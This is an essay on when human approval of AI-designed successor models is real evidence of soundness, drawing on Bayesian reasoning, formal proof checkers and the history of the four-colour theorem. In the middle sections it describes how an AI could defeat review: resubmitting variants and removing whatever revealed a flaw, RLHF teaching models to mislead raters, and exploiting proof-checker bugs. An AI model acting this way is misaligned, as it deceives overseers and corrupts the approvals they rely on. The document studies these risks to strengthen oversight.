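# When human approval of an AI-designed successor is evidence that the design is sound

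## When an approval counts as evidence

A successor design is a proposal that an AI developer will use to build its next model. It may concern the architecture (the layout of the network), the dataset, the training procedure or any other change that ends up in the finished system. People used to write these proposals themselves. AI systems now do much of the work, though people still approve the results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026).

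Suppose an AI agent proposes a new training recipe, which specifies the data a model sees, the order it sees them in, and the behaviour that training rewards. The agent runs a few dozen small experiments and reports that the next model will program better than the current one and be no more likely to deceive its users. A researcher reads the report and its charts and approves the recipe, and the developer commits weeks of computing to it. The recipe is sound if it has the safety and performance properties that the agent claims for it. Whether the researcher's approval is evidence that the recipe is sound is a separate question from whether the developer may proceed.

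### Permission and evidence

Human approval of an AI-designed successor is a recorded decision by responsible people that the design may go ahead. Once the right researcher gives it, it grants permission and establishes who is responsible for the decision, even if the researcher only skimmed the report. But it is evidence that the design is sound only to the extent that the researcher would have been less likely to approve an unsound one.

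Rules about AI development often require only permission. A 2024 consensus statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Bodkin and colleagues quote, holds that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". In reporting on its own research, Anthropic counts the AI as leading a task when the AI does most of the work from a high-level request while a human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". A person can meet either standard without understanding what they approve.

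The two kinds of approval were once hard to separate. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, point out that researchers who spent months producing a result had to understand it along the way, so their signature implied at least that understanding. AI agents have removed that guarantee, and "from the outside a signature looks the same as a review".

The more strongly an approval depends on whether the recipe is sound, the better evidence it is. Comprehension is one way to create that dependence, but a researcher may understand a recipe well and still overlook the flaw that matters. A researcher who understands little of a recipe, but approves it only after it passes a reliable test, still provides evidence from the test. Bodkin and colleagues therefore seem to go too far in calling approval without comprehension "meaningless".

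### The likelihood ratio

That dependence has a standard measure. Take the chance that a reviewer approves a sound design and divide it by the chance that the same reviewer approves an unsound one, which is the reviewer's false-pass rate:

likelihood ratio = P(approve | sound) / P(approve | unsound)

The vertical bar means "given that the design is". By Bayes' rule, the odds that a design is sound after an approval equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. If a reviewer approves everything, the ratio is 1 and their approval doesn't change the odds.

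If 800 of 1,000 designs are sound, a reviewer who approves 95% of sound designs will approve 760 of them. With a false-pass rate of 60%, the reviewer also approves 120 of the 200 unsound designs, so about 86% of the 880 approved designs are sound. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.60, or roughly 1.6, and approval raises confidence that a design is sound only from 80% to 86%. With a false-pass rate of 5%, the reviewer approves only 10 unsound designs, the ratio is 19, and confidence rises to about 99%.

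Both reviewers approve sound designs equally often, so the difference between them appears only when they review bad ones. Measuring that difference requires knowing which designs are bad, which is difficult in practice. Researchers usually get around this by planting errors and counting how many each reviewer misses.

How much confidence an approval justifies also depends on the share of designs that are sound before review. If only 20% are sound, approval from the reviewer who passes 60% of unsound designs raises confidence to 28%, while approval from the reviewer who passes 5% raises it to 83%. An organisation that trusts approvals of harder changes as much as approvals of easy ones can therefore be overconfident, even if its reviewers are as sharp as before, because fewer of the harder designs are likely to be sound.

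### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose a second reviewer, also with a 60% false-pass rate, approves the same design. If the two reviewers make errors independently, both will approve 36% of unsound designs and about 90% of sound ones. Two approvals are then about 2.5 times as likely for a sound design as for an unsound one, and confidence rises to about 91%. If the reviewers make exactly the same errors, the second will always approve a design that the first approved, so confidence stays at 86%.

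Real reviewers fall somewhere between these cases. Correlated errors are errors that several reviewers tend to make together, and some of the clearest measurements of them come from panels of AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models labelled the same items, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of them, 51 items in all. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula turns such a correlation, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges for a panel of k:

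effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with an error correlation of 0.39 would be worth about 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that a unanimous vote of ten judges was worth about 3.5 independent ones. Pairs of judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. In the example of the two reviewers, a correlation of 0.39 would raise confidence to about 89%. That increase is a little over half of what independent errors would give.

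These figures come from AI judges on short, self-contained items and may not apply to engineers reviewing a training recipe. Human reviewers have an advantage when an AI wrote the work because, as Gusev and Bernal Neira note, their errors are less correlated with the author's than a similar model's would be. But if every engineer on the panel reads the same AI-written summary instead of the underlying results, much of that advantage is probably lost.

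### Trying again until something passes

Suppose an AI produces 20 variants of one unsound design and submits each to the careful reviewer, who has a 5% false-pass rate. If each variant has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. With 14 variants, that chance is already above 50%.

Given 20 attempts, a sound design is almost sure to be approved at least once, and an unsound one has about a 64% chance. The likelihood ratio for "something was approved in the end" is therefore about 1/0.64, or 1.6, the same as for the careless reviewer. A developer with no record of the rejected variants would conclude that the approved design is 99% likely to be sound, when the right figure is 86%.

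The calculation assumes that the reviewer judges each variant independently. A reviewer who reliably spots the flaw will catch it in all 20 variants, so resubmitting doesn't help. But an AI that reads the reasons for each rejection can remove whatever revealed the flaw, so its chances improve with each attempt and the 64% estimate is too low.

Training can make the same kind of selection before any reviewer sees the work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people or a model of their preferences score an AI's outputs, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more common. Correct work scores well, but so does incorrect work whose faults the raters miss, so training reinforces both. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems, where a computer could check the answers. It measured the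 false-pass rate, which it calls the "human false positive rate", or how often people judged wrong answers to be correct. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers computed this rate only on problems the model got wrong both before and after training. The rate rose, and approval increased more than correctness did.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, expect the same of AI systems that do safety research, where optimising for approval would concentrate the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Their argument does not require an AI that intends to deceive. It also does not establish how large the effect is, and training on feedback improves the work too, which by itself would raise confidence in approved designs. Suppose training raises the share of sound designs from 80% to 90% but also raises the false-pass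 rate from 5% to 30%. Confidence after an approval then falls from about 99% to about 97%, although the designs are better on average. With a small enough rise in the false-pass rate, confidence would have gone up. Nobody can tell from the approvals alone which case applies.

### What a reviewer has to trust

The most careful thinking about what makes a false-pass rate low concerns mathematics, where people have long had to decide whether to believe proofs they could not read in full. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) splits the problem into two questions. The first, "Is it a theorem?", is a formal question about whether each step follows from the rules, and a machine can answer it. The second, "What theorem is it?", is about whether the formula at the end means what people take it to mean. Only a person can answer that, because it requires comparing the formula with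 an informal idea in someone's head. Relying on a machine for the formal question also raises the problem of why anyone should believe the machine.

A reviewer may be trusting that the claim captures what people meant, that the argument supports the claim, and that whatever checked the argument works. Each assumption could be wrong in the case of the training recipe. In the report, "no more inclined to deceive" may have come to mean only a score on one honesty test. The small experiments may not predict how a full-sized model behaves. The program that graded the test may contain a bug.

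A faulty checker can be easy to miss because the claims it approves may still be true. Gusev and Bernal Neira ran agents that built a pipeline to certify bounds on the solutions of optimisation problems. The agents at first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. A later audit, also by an agent, found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected. After repairs, 188 of the original certificates survived. Nobody showed any of the bounds to be false, but the original program's approval was no longer a reason to believe them.

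### Formal proof

Much of the later discussion uses terms from formal proof, a method developed by mathematicians and computer scientists. A formal proof is written in steps so small that a program can check each one against fixed rules of logic. Software for writing and checking such proofs is called a proof assistant. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists HOL Light, Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean among the main ones. Lean is the most popular with mathematicians, who have built a shared library for it, Mathlib, with nearly 300,000 theorems.

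A user of a proof assistant usually writes a script that calls tactics, small programs that find the tiny steps of a proof and assemble them. The assistant then passes the full derivation to its kernel, the small part of the software that does the final checking. A bug in a tactic may waste the user's time, but it cannot make a bad proof pass a correct kernel, because the kernel checks every step regardless of where it came from. It therefore doesn't matter whether a mathematician or an AI wrote the script. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had generated in 11 days. By Hales's account it runs to 13 million lines, far more than any referee could read.

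Pollack argues that a reader can come to believe such a proof by understanding the checker instead. A simple checking program is much shorter than most interesting formal proofs, and anyone who has read it and believes it correct has a reason to believe whatever it accepts. This saves effort only while the checker stays small. Pollack reports a remark by the computer scientist J Moore that, for a long time, anyone who wanted to believe everything the early prover NQTHM had checked would have done better to read the proofs, because the prover's code was longer than all of them together.

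Small kernels still have bugs, and in July 2026 Ramana Kumar found one in Lean's. According to the release notes for Lean (2026), a malicious program could use it to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. Kumar had used AI assistance to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers, and had published it. The disproof passed because of the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the report, according to the excerpt from their post-mortem that skybrian posted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

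Users can guard against such bugs by running a proof through several checkers that different people wrote. As in the second-reviewer calculation, the benefit depends on how independent the checkers' errors are. Nanoda, a separately written checker for Lean proofs, did not share the July bug, but it had had an unrelated one, and a single crafted proof could exploit both. According to the notes for a later release of Lean, its developers fixed another kernel bug and found that nanoda had accepted the same bogus proof, so separate authorship had not made the errors fully independent. People usually worry that an AI would look for such bugs because exploiting one is easier than proving the theorem. Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, had not yet seen an AI agent try this without being told to when writing *Riemann con leche*. Even so, Lean's reference manual advises users to treat unreviewed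 AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious.

No checker can determine whether the statement it has checked is the one people wanted. That statement is the specification, a precise account of what a program, proof or system is supposed to achieve. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean is to let a, b and c range over the natural numbers. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the resulting statement is false, even though Lean accepts it as well-formed.

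That slip at least blocks any valid proof, so somebody would notice. A statement weaker than intended does more damage, because it can be proved and the proof can look like success. A competent person can guard against this by reading the statement and every definition it uses, which is usually far less to read than the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified an AI-written proof of 17 million lines for a statement that experts had already vetted for Mathlib.

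Other statements are harder to check. The AI company Axiom recently announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The definitions behind the theorem's statement take up around 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, according to the Xena blog, whose author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones. The blog's author thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

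## The four-colour theorem

In June 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, mathematicians at the University of Illinois, finished a proof of the four-colour theorem. No one could check it just by reading it, because part of it was a computation that had taken about 1,200 hours of computer time. Other mathematicians had to decide whether to accept the proof.

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border have different colours. Countries that touch only at a corner may share a colour. Each country must be a single connected piece, because a map whose countries own detached territory can need five colours. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852 while colouring the counties of England, as Wilson recounts in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (2016).

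### The smallest map that would need five colours

Appel and Haken's proof starts by assuming that the theorem is false. Some maps then need five colours, and one of them has the fewest countries. Four colours are enough for every smaller map. The proof shows that this smallest counterexample cannot exist.

Mathematicians replace each country with a point, because points are easier to work with, and draw a line between two points whenever their countries share a border. The task is then to colour the points so that no line joins two of the same colour. Any colouring that works with extra lines also works without them, so mathematicians add lines until every region between them is a triangle. The degree of a point is the number of lines that meet at it.

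Suppose the smallest counterexample has a point with three or fewer neighbours. Without that point, the graph is smaller, so four colours are enough for it. The point's neighbours use at most three of those colours, which leaves one for the point. Four colours are therefore enough for the whole graph, so it is not a counterexample.

Degree four needs one more idea, which the barrister Alfred Kempe published in 1879. Remove the point and colour the rest as before. The only difficulty arises when its neighbours use all four colours, say red, blue, green and yellow in order around it. In that case, collect every point reachable from the red neighbour along a path of red and green points. Swapping red and green throughout this collection, now called a Kempe chain, keeps the colouring valid. If the green neighbour is not in the chain, it stays green while the red neighbour turns green, so red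 is free for the missing point.

If the green neighbour is in the chain, a path of red and green points joins it to the red neighbour. Together with the missing point, that path forms a closed loop, with the blue neighbour on one side and the yellow neighbour on the other. No path of blue and yellow points can cross the loop. Swapping blue and yellow in the chain that starts at the blue neighbour therefore doesn't change the yellow neighbour's colour, and blue becomes free for the missing point.

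Every point in the smallest counterexample must therefore have degree five or more. A formula of Leonhard Euler's limits the degrees further. If d is the degree of a point, then adding up 6 − d over all the points always gives 12:

Σ (6 − d) = 12

Only points of degree five add a positive amount, and each adds 1, so the counterexample must have at least 12 of them. Kempe believed he could rule these out too by making two swaps at once. In 1890 Percy Heawood showed that the two swaps can interfere with each other and leave neighbouring points with the same colour. Kempe's paper was only eight pages long, and its error had gone unnoticed for 11 years.

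### Unavoidable sets and discharging

Later mathematicians replaced the single point of degree five with larger patches, called configurations. A configuration is reducible if it cannot appear in the smallest counterexample. Mathematicians usually prove this by showing that any colouring of the points outside the configuration can be extended to the points inside after suitable colour swaps.

George Birkhoff found an important example in 1913. It has four points of degree five, arranged as two triangles with a common side and surrounded by a ring of six other points. Wilson gives 31 essentially different ways to colour the ring. Sixteen of them extend inward immediately, and colour swaps turn the other 15 into colourings that do. A person can check all 31, but a ring of 14 points has 199,291 such colourings.

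A set of configurations is unavoidable if the smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of them. If every configuration in an unavoidable set is reducible, the theorem follows, because the smallest counterexample would have to contain a configuration that cannot appear in it.

Mathematicians prove that a set is unavoidable by a method called discharging. They give each point a charge of 6 − d, where d is the number of its neighbours, which makes the total 12. Then they move charge between points according to fixed rules. This never changes the total, so at least one point must end with a positive charge. If the rules can leave a positive charge only where a configuration from the set is present, the set is unavoidable.

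Paul Wernicke proved a simple case in 1904, showing that the smallest counterexample must contain a point of degree five next to another of degree five or six. If it didn't, every neighbour of a degree-five point would have degree seven or more. Each degree-five point starts with a charge of 1 and gives a fifth of it to each of its five neighbours, so it ends with zero. Points of degree six start with zero and receive nothing, so they also end with zero.

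That leaves the points of degree k, where k is at least 7. Such a point starts with a charge of 6 − k. Its neighbours form a ring around it, and no two consecutive neighbours can both have degree five, so at most half of them do. Its final charge is therefore at most

6 − k + (k/2)(1/5) = 6 − 0.9k

For k = 7 this is −0.3, and it falls further as k grows. No point ends with a positive charge, which is impossible when the total is 12.

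Wernicke's set did not prove the theorem, because nobody could show that his two configurations were reducible. The computer scientist Edward Moore later built a map in which every reducible configuration had a ring of at least 12 points. Any set that proved the theorem would therefore need at least one configuration that large, with tens of thousands of ring colourings to check.

### The 1976 proof

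Appel and Haken developed their rules and their set of configurations together. Where the rules left a positive charge, they looked for a nearby configuration that was likely to be reducible, then used a computer to test it. If the test ran for more than 90 minutes on one machine, or 30 minutes on a faster one, they abandoned that configuration and found others to replace it.

In earlier experiments a program had done the discharging as well, and Appel and Haken recalled that its approaches were often "far more clever than those we would have tried". But later changes to the method would have meant rewriting the program, so they did the final discharging by hand. It used 487 rules, and they had to examine about 10,000 neighbourhoods of positively charged points. The computer tested about 2,000 configurations. The first version of the proof used 1,936 of them, and the published version used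 1,482, after Appel and Haken removed repeats and any configuration that contained a smaller one in the set.

They estimated that someone working full-time would need about five years to check the computer's output for a single difficult configuration by hand. Most of the early unease was about this part of the proof. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) describes a worry that a power surge might have made the computer miss the one configuration that mattered.

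### What the checkers found

Before the announcement, Appel's daughter Laurel spent a month checking 700 pages of detailed working. She found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors, and corrected all but 50 herself. Repairing the rest took five days. According to *Kenneth and Laurel Appel, In Memoriam*, some mistakes involved the connection between the discharging and the input to the reducibility program, and finding errors made the authors more confident in the proof.

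That reaction was reasonable for the theorem itself. Appel and Haken could easily replace a configuration that turned out not to be reducible, and Haken thought this flexibility gave them, in effect, thousands of proofs. But the repairs were weaker evidence that the written proof was free of errors. If the 50 harder mistakes were 95% of all such mistakes, two or three remained.

An earlier attempt had no such flexibility. In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who directed the computer centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory, reduced the problem to one configuration. Heinrich Heesch, the German mathematician who had developed much of the method, recognised it from his list of reducible configurations. Shimamoto asked for another check anyway. After 26 hours of computing, it showed that the configuration did not have the property he needed, so the proof failed.

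Appel and Haken sent their paper to the *Illinois Journal of Mathematics* mainly so that they could suggest the referees. That would normally make the referees' approval weaker evidence, but Frank Allaire, who refereed the reducibility part, was a rival. He expected to finish his own proof within months, and Haken considered Allaire's methods for testing reducibility much better than the ones he and Appel had used. Allaire was well placed to find a serious mistake and had a strong reason to look for one. Different programs on different computers also confirmed the reducibility results.

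Jean Mayer, a French expert on the problem, refereed the discharging part. Appel spent much of a sabbatical in Montpellier going through it with him step by step and answering his questions. The refereeing was unusually thorough, but a reader guided through an argument by its author may be more likely to share the author's mistakes than one who works alone.

Ulrich Schmidt, a German engineering student, later checked part of the discharging independently for his master's thesis. He got through about 40% of it in the year he had, according to Thomas's 1998 article *An update on the Four-Color Theorem*. Schmidt found an error that took Haken two weeks to correct. At the same rate, the other 60% would contain one or two more errors, although a single error is a poor basis for an estimate.

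Schmidt's discovery probably started the rumours of a major flaw that spread in the early 1980s. Appel and Haken answered the rumours in a 1986 article, in which they also admitted that few mathematicians had read their papers "in any detail". Their 1989 book corrected all the errors known by then. None of these errors overturned the theorem, but as far as Thomas knew in 1998, nobody had independently checked all of the part that was supposed to be checkable by hand.

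### Does an unreadable proof count?

Philosophers were more interested in the part of the proof that people could not check. Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that a proof is normally convincing, surveyable and possible to write out formally. A proof is surveyable if a person can read through it and check it. Appel and Haken's proof was not surveyable, because no person could read through the computer's work on reducibility.

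Mathematicians who accepted that work relied on the program and the machine, which they trusted for empirical reasons, as a physicist trusts an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the four-colour theorem as proved must either change what "proof" means or admit that part of mathematics now rests on experiment.

Tymoczko illustrated the point with a story about Simon, a brilliant mathematician on Mars. Simon first wins people's trust with proofs they can follow. Later he only reports that he has verified a result, and other Martians begin to write "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer had the same form. We may have better evidence that the computer is reliable than the Martians have for Simon, but it is still evidence about a source, not a proof we have followed.

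Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people check one. On his view, surveyability helps us find out whether an argument is correct, but an argument that nobody can survey may still be a proof. This seems right as a point about the word "proof", but it doesn't solve the practical problem of deciding whether to believe the result.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also in 1980, denied that the four-colour proof had introduced anything new. Anyone who relies on a calculation assumes that the method is sound, that the instructions implement it correctly, that the person or machine following them made no mistakes, and that the reported answer is the one obtained. These assumptions are empirical even when a person calculates by hand. Mathematics had therefore depended on experience long before 1976.

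The mathematician Ted Swart, who had worked with Allaire on a competing proof, thought computers were often the safer choice because people's attention wanders and "Computers do not get tired". The history of the theorem supports him up to a point. Mathematicians could check all of Kempe's proof themselves but missed its error for 11 years, as they did with another false proof that Peter Guthrie Tait published in 1880. In Appel and Haken's proof, the error that took two weeks to repair was in the part done by hand.

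Tymoczko was nevertheless right that trusting a computation no one has read requires separate evidence. Being able to repeat the work with a program that someone else wrote is stronger evidence than a good reputation, which is all the Martians have to go on.

Ian Stewart, a mathematician and popular writer, complained instead that the proof gave him no idea why the theorem is true. The answer looked to him like "a kind of monstrous coincidence". His objection would apply even if every step were certain.

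### The shorter proof of 1997

Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to verify Appel and Haken's proof and gave up after a week. According to Wilson, their main concern was the complicated discharging done by hand, not the use of a computer. They decided to find their own proof using the same general approach.

In *The Four-Colour Theorem* (1994, published in a journal in 1997), Robertson, Sanders and colleagues needed only 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. They used a computer for both parts of the proof because they considered it more reliable than people for long case checks. The discharging part was about 13,000 lines in a formal language. A person could check any one line, but Thomas, a co-author, admitted that he and his colleagues lacked the persistence to check them all.

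Others could now repeat the work on an ordinary computer in a few hours. Three students also wrote their own programs to check it. Tom Fowler verified the reducibility part, Christopher Heckman rewrote the unavoidability part in a different programming language, and Gašper Fijavž confirmed both parts.

This removed the need to trust a hand check that nobody had repeated in full. Readers still had to trust the written mathematics, which was of ordinary length and difficulty, as well as the programs, the compilers that translated them into machine instructions, and the hardware. Thomas argued that a computer fault was extremely unlikely to produce the same wrong answer on every machine and with every compiler. That is a good answer to the worry about electrical surges, but it doesn't rule out a mistake in the program itself, which would recur on every machine. The students' programs were better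 evidence against such a mistake.

Mathematicians accepted the new proof immediately, according to Quanta Magazine. They probably accepted it more readily than the 1976 proof partly because they were more familiar with computers, which would have helped an unsound proof as well. But the new proof was also much easier to test, and that would not have helped an unsound proof.

### Gonthier's formal proof

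The computer scientist Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, turned the 1997 approach into a formal proof, which they completed in 2004 and announced in 2005. The proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, checked about 60,000 lines covering both the mathematical argument and the calculations. Readers no longer had to trust the earlier programs or the written argument that connected their results to the theorem. They still had to trust Coq's kernel and the hardware, and that the formal statement expressed the theorem correctly.

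The statement is fairly easy to inspect. It defines a map as a collection of non-overlapping regions of the plane, each of them connected. Two regions count as neighbours if their boundaries meet somewhere other than a corner, which is a point where at least three regions meet. A reader can compare these definitions with the ordinary theorem and see that they exclude countries with detached territory.

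Some definitions are harder to judge. DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, describe an early Isabelle proof of a theorem about prime numbers that was true only because no number satisfied its definition of "prime". Mathematicians look for such mistakes by trying definitions on many test cases, and DeDeo and Duede point out that this gives them inductive evidence, much as an experiment would. Some of what Tymoczko noticed therefore still applies to formal proof, but to a few definitions rather than 1,200 hours of computing.

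DeDeo and Duede also distinguish confirming a theorem from confirming a particular proof of it. Gonthier's work confirms the four-colour theorem and closely follows the 1997 argument, but it does not establish that Appel and Haken's 487 rules worked as published. This hardly matters for a theorem, because any correct proof is enough to establish it. It would matter to someone who wanted to know how far to trust the people who approved the earlier proof.

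### The proofs of 2026

In March 2026, Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues published a new proof in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*. They wanted a faster way to colour maps. The 1997 method removes one configuration at a time, and its running time grows with the square of the number of countries, n. The new method removes many at once and takes time proportional to n log n. The new proof is not simpler, because it needs a set of 8,202 configurations to guarantee that enough of them are always available.

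Their programs had to cover more than 2^100 possible neighbourhoods, so they examined large groups together. The final checks take a couple of hours on a computer with 256 cores. The computation was so large that it needed a fast language, so the programs are written in C++. People can read the description of each algorithm and then check separately that the code matches it. There is no formal proof, because that would require a proof assistant with an accepted formal account of C++. Readers therefore have to take more on trust than they do with Gonthier's proof, but the result is stronger.

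The new proof provides evidence for the original theorem that is only partly independent of earlier proofs. Inoue and colleagues took their discharging rules from John Steinberger's 2008 proof, and their reducibility program closely resembles the one from 1997. However, they examined a geometric condition that earlier proofs had not addressed explicitly, and confirmed by computer that the configurations from 1997 and 2008 satisfy it.

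The researchers also asked Google's Gemini to check their pseudocode and programs, and published its suggested description of that check. According to that description, the check ensured that the software "flawlessly executes the deductive mathematics". The researchers' own statement that using Gemini "is no guarantee of correctness" is more accurate, since they report no measurement of how many errors it would have missed.

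In October 2026, *Four-Coloring Planar Graphs in Linear Time* reduced the running time again, to a constant multiple of n. It relies on the graph theory of the March paper, so a flaw there could affect both. Anyone can test the colouring methods on particular maps, because checking a finished colouring is easy. A failure would expose an error somewhere, but the methods could pass on every map tested and still fail on others.

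A proof without a computer still seems far away. *A new way to prove configuration reducibility using gauge theory* (2024) uses ideas from mathematical physics to show that Birkhoff's configuration is reducible, and its authors hope to extend the method to other configurations. But Birkhoff's is the smallest of the 633 configurations in the 1997 proof, and people could already prove by hand that it is reducible.

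### What the first approval was worth

By 1977 mathematicians had good reason to believe the theorem, but less reason to believe that every page of the published proof was correct. Approval of the reducibility part was strong evidence, because a capable rival had refereed it and other programs could reproduce the results. Approval of the discharging part was weaker evidence. We now know that the referees missed at least one substantial error in it, and the two best-known earlier proofs had also been published with errors. The theorem survived mainly because the method allowed local repairs, which did not depend on the referees' approval.

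The 1997 proof added the most evidence, because it replaced the part that had received the least independent checking. Gonthier's proof added less because few people still doubted the theorem by then, but it did rule out mistakes that the 1997 team and the students who rewrote its programs might all have made. The two decades between the first proof and the second added surprisingly little evidence by themselves. A long period without a fatal error is reassuring only if people are looking for one, and by Appel and Haken's own account hardly anyone was.

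## The dispute over proving programs correct

Mathematicians grew more confident in the four-colour theorem as they shortened its proof, rewrote its programs and repeated the checks. In 1979, Tymoczko asked whether a proof that no person can check in full still counts as a proof. The same year, three computer scientists argued that people come to believe any theorem through the work others do on it, and that proofs about computer programs would never gain acceptance this way.

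Program verification means proving that a program meets its specification on every input the specification allows, whereas a test covers only the inputs that someone tries. To verify a sorting program, for example, a person or a machine must prove that, given any list, the program eventually stops and leaves the same items in the right order. Some supporters hoped such proofs would become routine. The designers of the programming language Euclid expected people to verify every program written in it. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that verification was "bound to fail".

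### How a theorem earns belief

De Millo and colleagues began by describing how often published mathematics is wrong. They cited Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year. Some of these are later contradicted, most are ignored, and only a tiny fraction are believed by any sizeable group of mathematicians. Errors come to light because other mathematicians find them, and hardly ever because someone has translated the proof into formal logic.

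On this account, a proof is a message. A mathematician explains an idea to a colleague at a blackboard, and reconsiders it if the colleague is unconvinced. In an earlier version of the paper, presented at a conference in 1977, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis list what happens to a theorem before mathematicians believe it. People read it, referee and review it, discuss it, put it in their own words, generalise it, use it and connect it with other theorems. Few theorems go through all of this. Simple and important ones go through the most, because more people want to work on them.

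The later stages add evidence that a first reading cannot. If someone generalises a false theorem, the general version will also be false, so people have another chance to notice the error. Different proofs of the same result also help. Carl Friedrich Gauss found at least half a dozen proofs of one law about prime numbers, and by 2019 there were more than 200, according to Lipton's look back at the dispute, *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019).

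One story in the 1979 paper supports expert reading less than De Millo and colleagues suggest. An American group and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same homotopy group, an algebraic object that topologists use to study shapes. They exchanged proofs. One of the proofs had to be wrong, and each group had every reason to find the mistake in the other's, but neither could. A third group then obtained the American answer by a different proof, and the Japanese group withdrew to reconsider. De Millo and colleagues concluded that a proof by itself adds little confidence. But expert reading had also failed, under close to ideal conditions, and opinion shifted only after the third group worked out the answer again.

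### Why program proofs seemed different

De Millo and colleagues thought that program proofs would get none of this attention. The proof of even a small program could fill dozens of pages with routine substitutions. They imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". Nobody would read those lines, explain them to a friend or borrow an idea from them, so anyone who believed the proof would have to take it on faith.

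Their objection to specifications has held up better. No formal proof can show that a specification captures what people want, as Pollack would later argue about theorems. A person can judge that easily for a textbook algorithm. The specification of a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers fits on one line and has not changed for centuries. But the specification of working software may be as long as the program and may change every day. The payroll of the French national railway used more than 3,000 pay rates, including different ones for travelling uphill and downhill. Checking a formal version of those rules would be much the same job as checking the payroll program. A formal version of "no more likely to deceive its users" would be harder still to check, because nobody has an informal rulebook to compare it with.

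They also pointed out that a proof of agreement between a program and its specification is worth little unless the two have separate origins. When a program fails, programmers use the specification to repair it, or they change the specification based on what the program does. After enough repairs, the two may contain the same mistake, and a proof that they agree will not expose it. Such correlated errors would probably be worse if one AI system wrote both.

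Supporters of verification hoped to prove small algorithms correct and combine those proofs into proofs of large systems. De Millo and colleagues replied that large systems are not made of small algorithms. They cited an estimate that more than half of the code in a production system is user interfaces and error messages. Changing one line can wreck a program in ways nobody predicted, and they saw no reason to think a proof would carry over to a program that differed by only one line.

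De Millo and colleagues also feared what would happen if verification appeared to succeed. Designers who are sure that a system cannot fail tend to remove its safeguards, so that when it does fail, it fails badly. Euclid's designers made no special provision for handling run-time errors, because such errors "should not occur in verified programs". De Millo and colleagues compared this to the *Titanic*. They wanted programmers to aim for reliability, as engineers do, instead of perfection. In the 1977 version, they had ended more hopefully, suggesting that reusable components and proofs written at a higher level than the code could make verification part of ordinary mathematical practice. In the 1979 version, they kept the advice about reuse but dropped the optimism about verification.

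### Dijkstra, Lamport and Maurer reply

Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of proving programs correct, answered the conference version in *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*. He called the main claim obviously wrong, since proofs had already greatly raised people's confidence in particular programs. He considered the imagined verifier, which produced about 66 lines of proof for each line of program, a caricature. Researchers were exchanging shorter and more elegant proofs, and finding theorems that have concise proofs is part of a mathematician's job. De Millo and colleagues had noted that some simple statements have impossibly long proofs, but they had not shown that anyone would need those statements to verify a program.

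Dijkstra also guessed that the authors were hostile because they were attached to the programming language APL, but this has no bearing on whether they were right. More importantly, he shared their assumption that a good program proof is one that people can read. The proofs for the largest verified systems, which came later, do not rely on that assumption.

Leslie Lamport, another computer scientist, replied in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), a collection of readers' letters in Communications of the ACM. He pointed out that the issue containing the essay also set out the journal's rules for publishing programs, which covered indentation, comments and acceptable dialects of Fortran but did not require anyone to show that a program was correct. Lamport compared testing a program on a few cases to checking a theorem of geometry by drawing a few diagrams. He thought a theorem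 either follows from its axioms or does not, and he rejected the idea that its correctness could be "decided by a general election".

Lamport asked only that programmers convince readers that their programs are correct in the way mathematicians convince one another, with arguments people can follow. De Millo and colleagues had themselves recommended the standard of "real mathematical proofs", so the two sides were closer on this point than they sounded.

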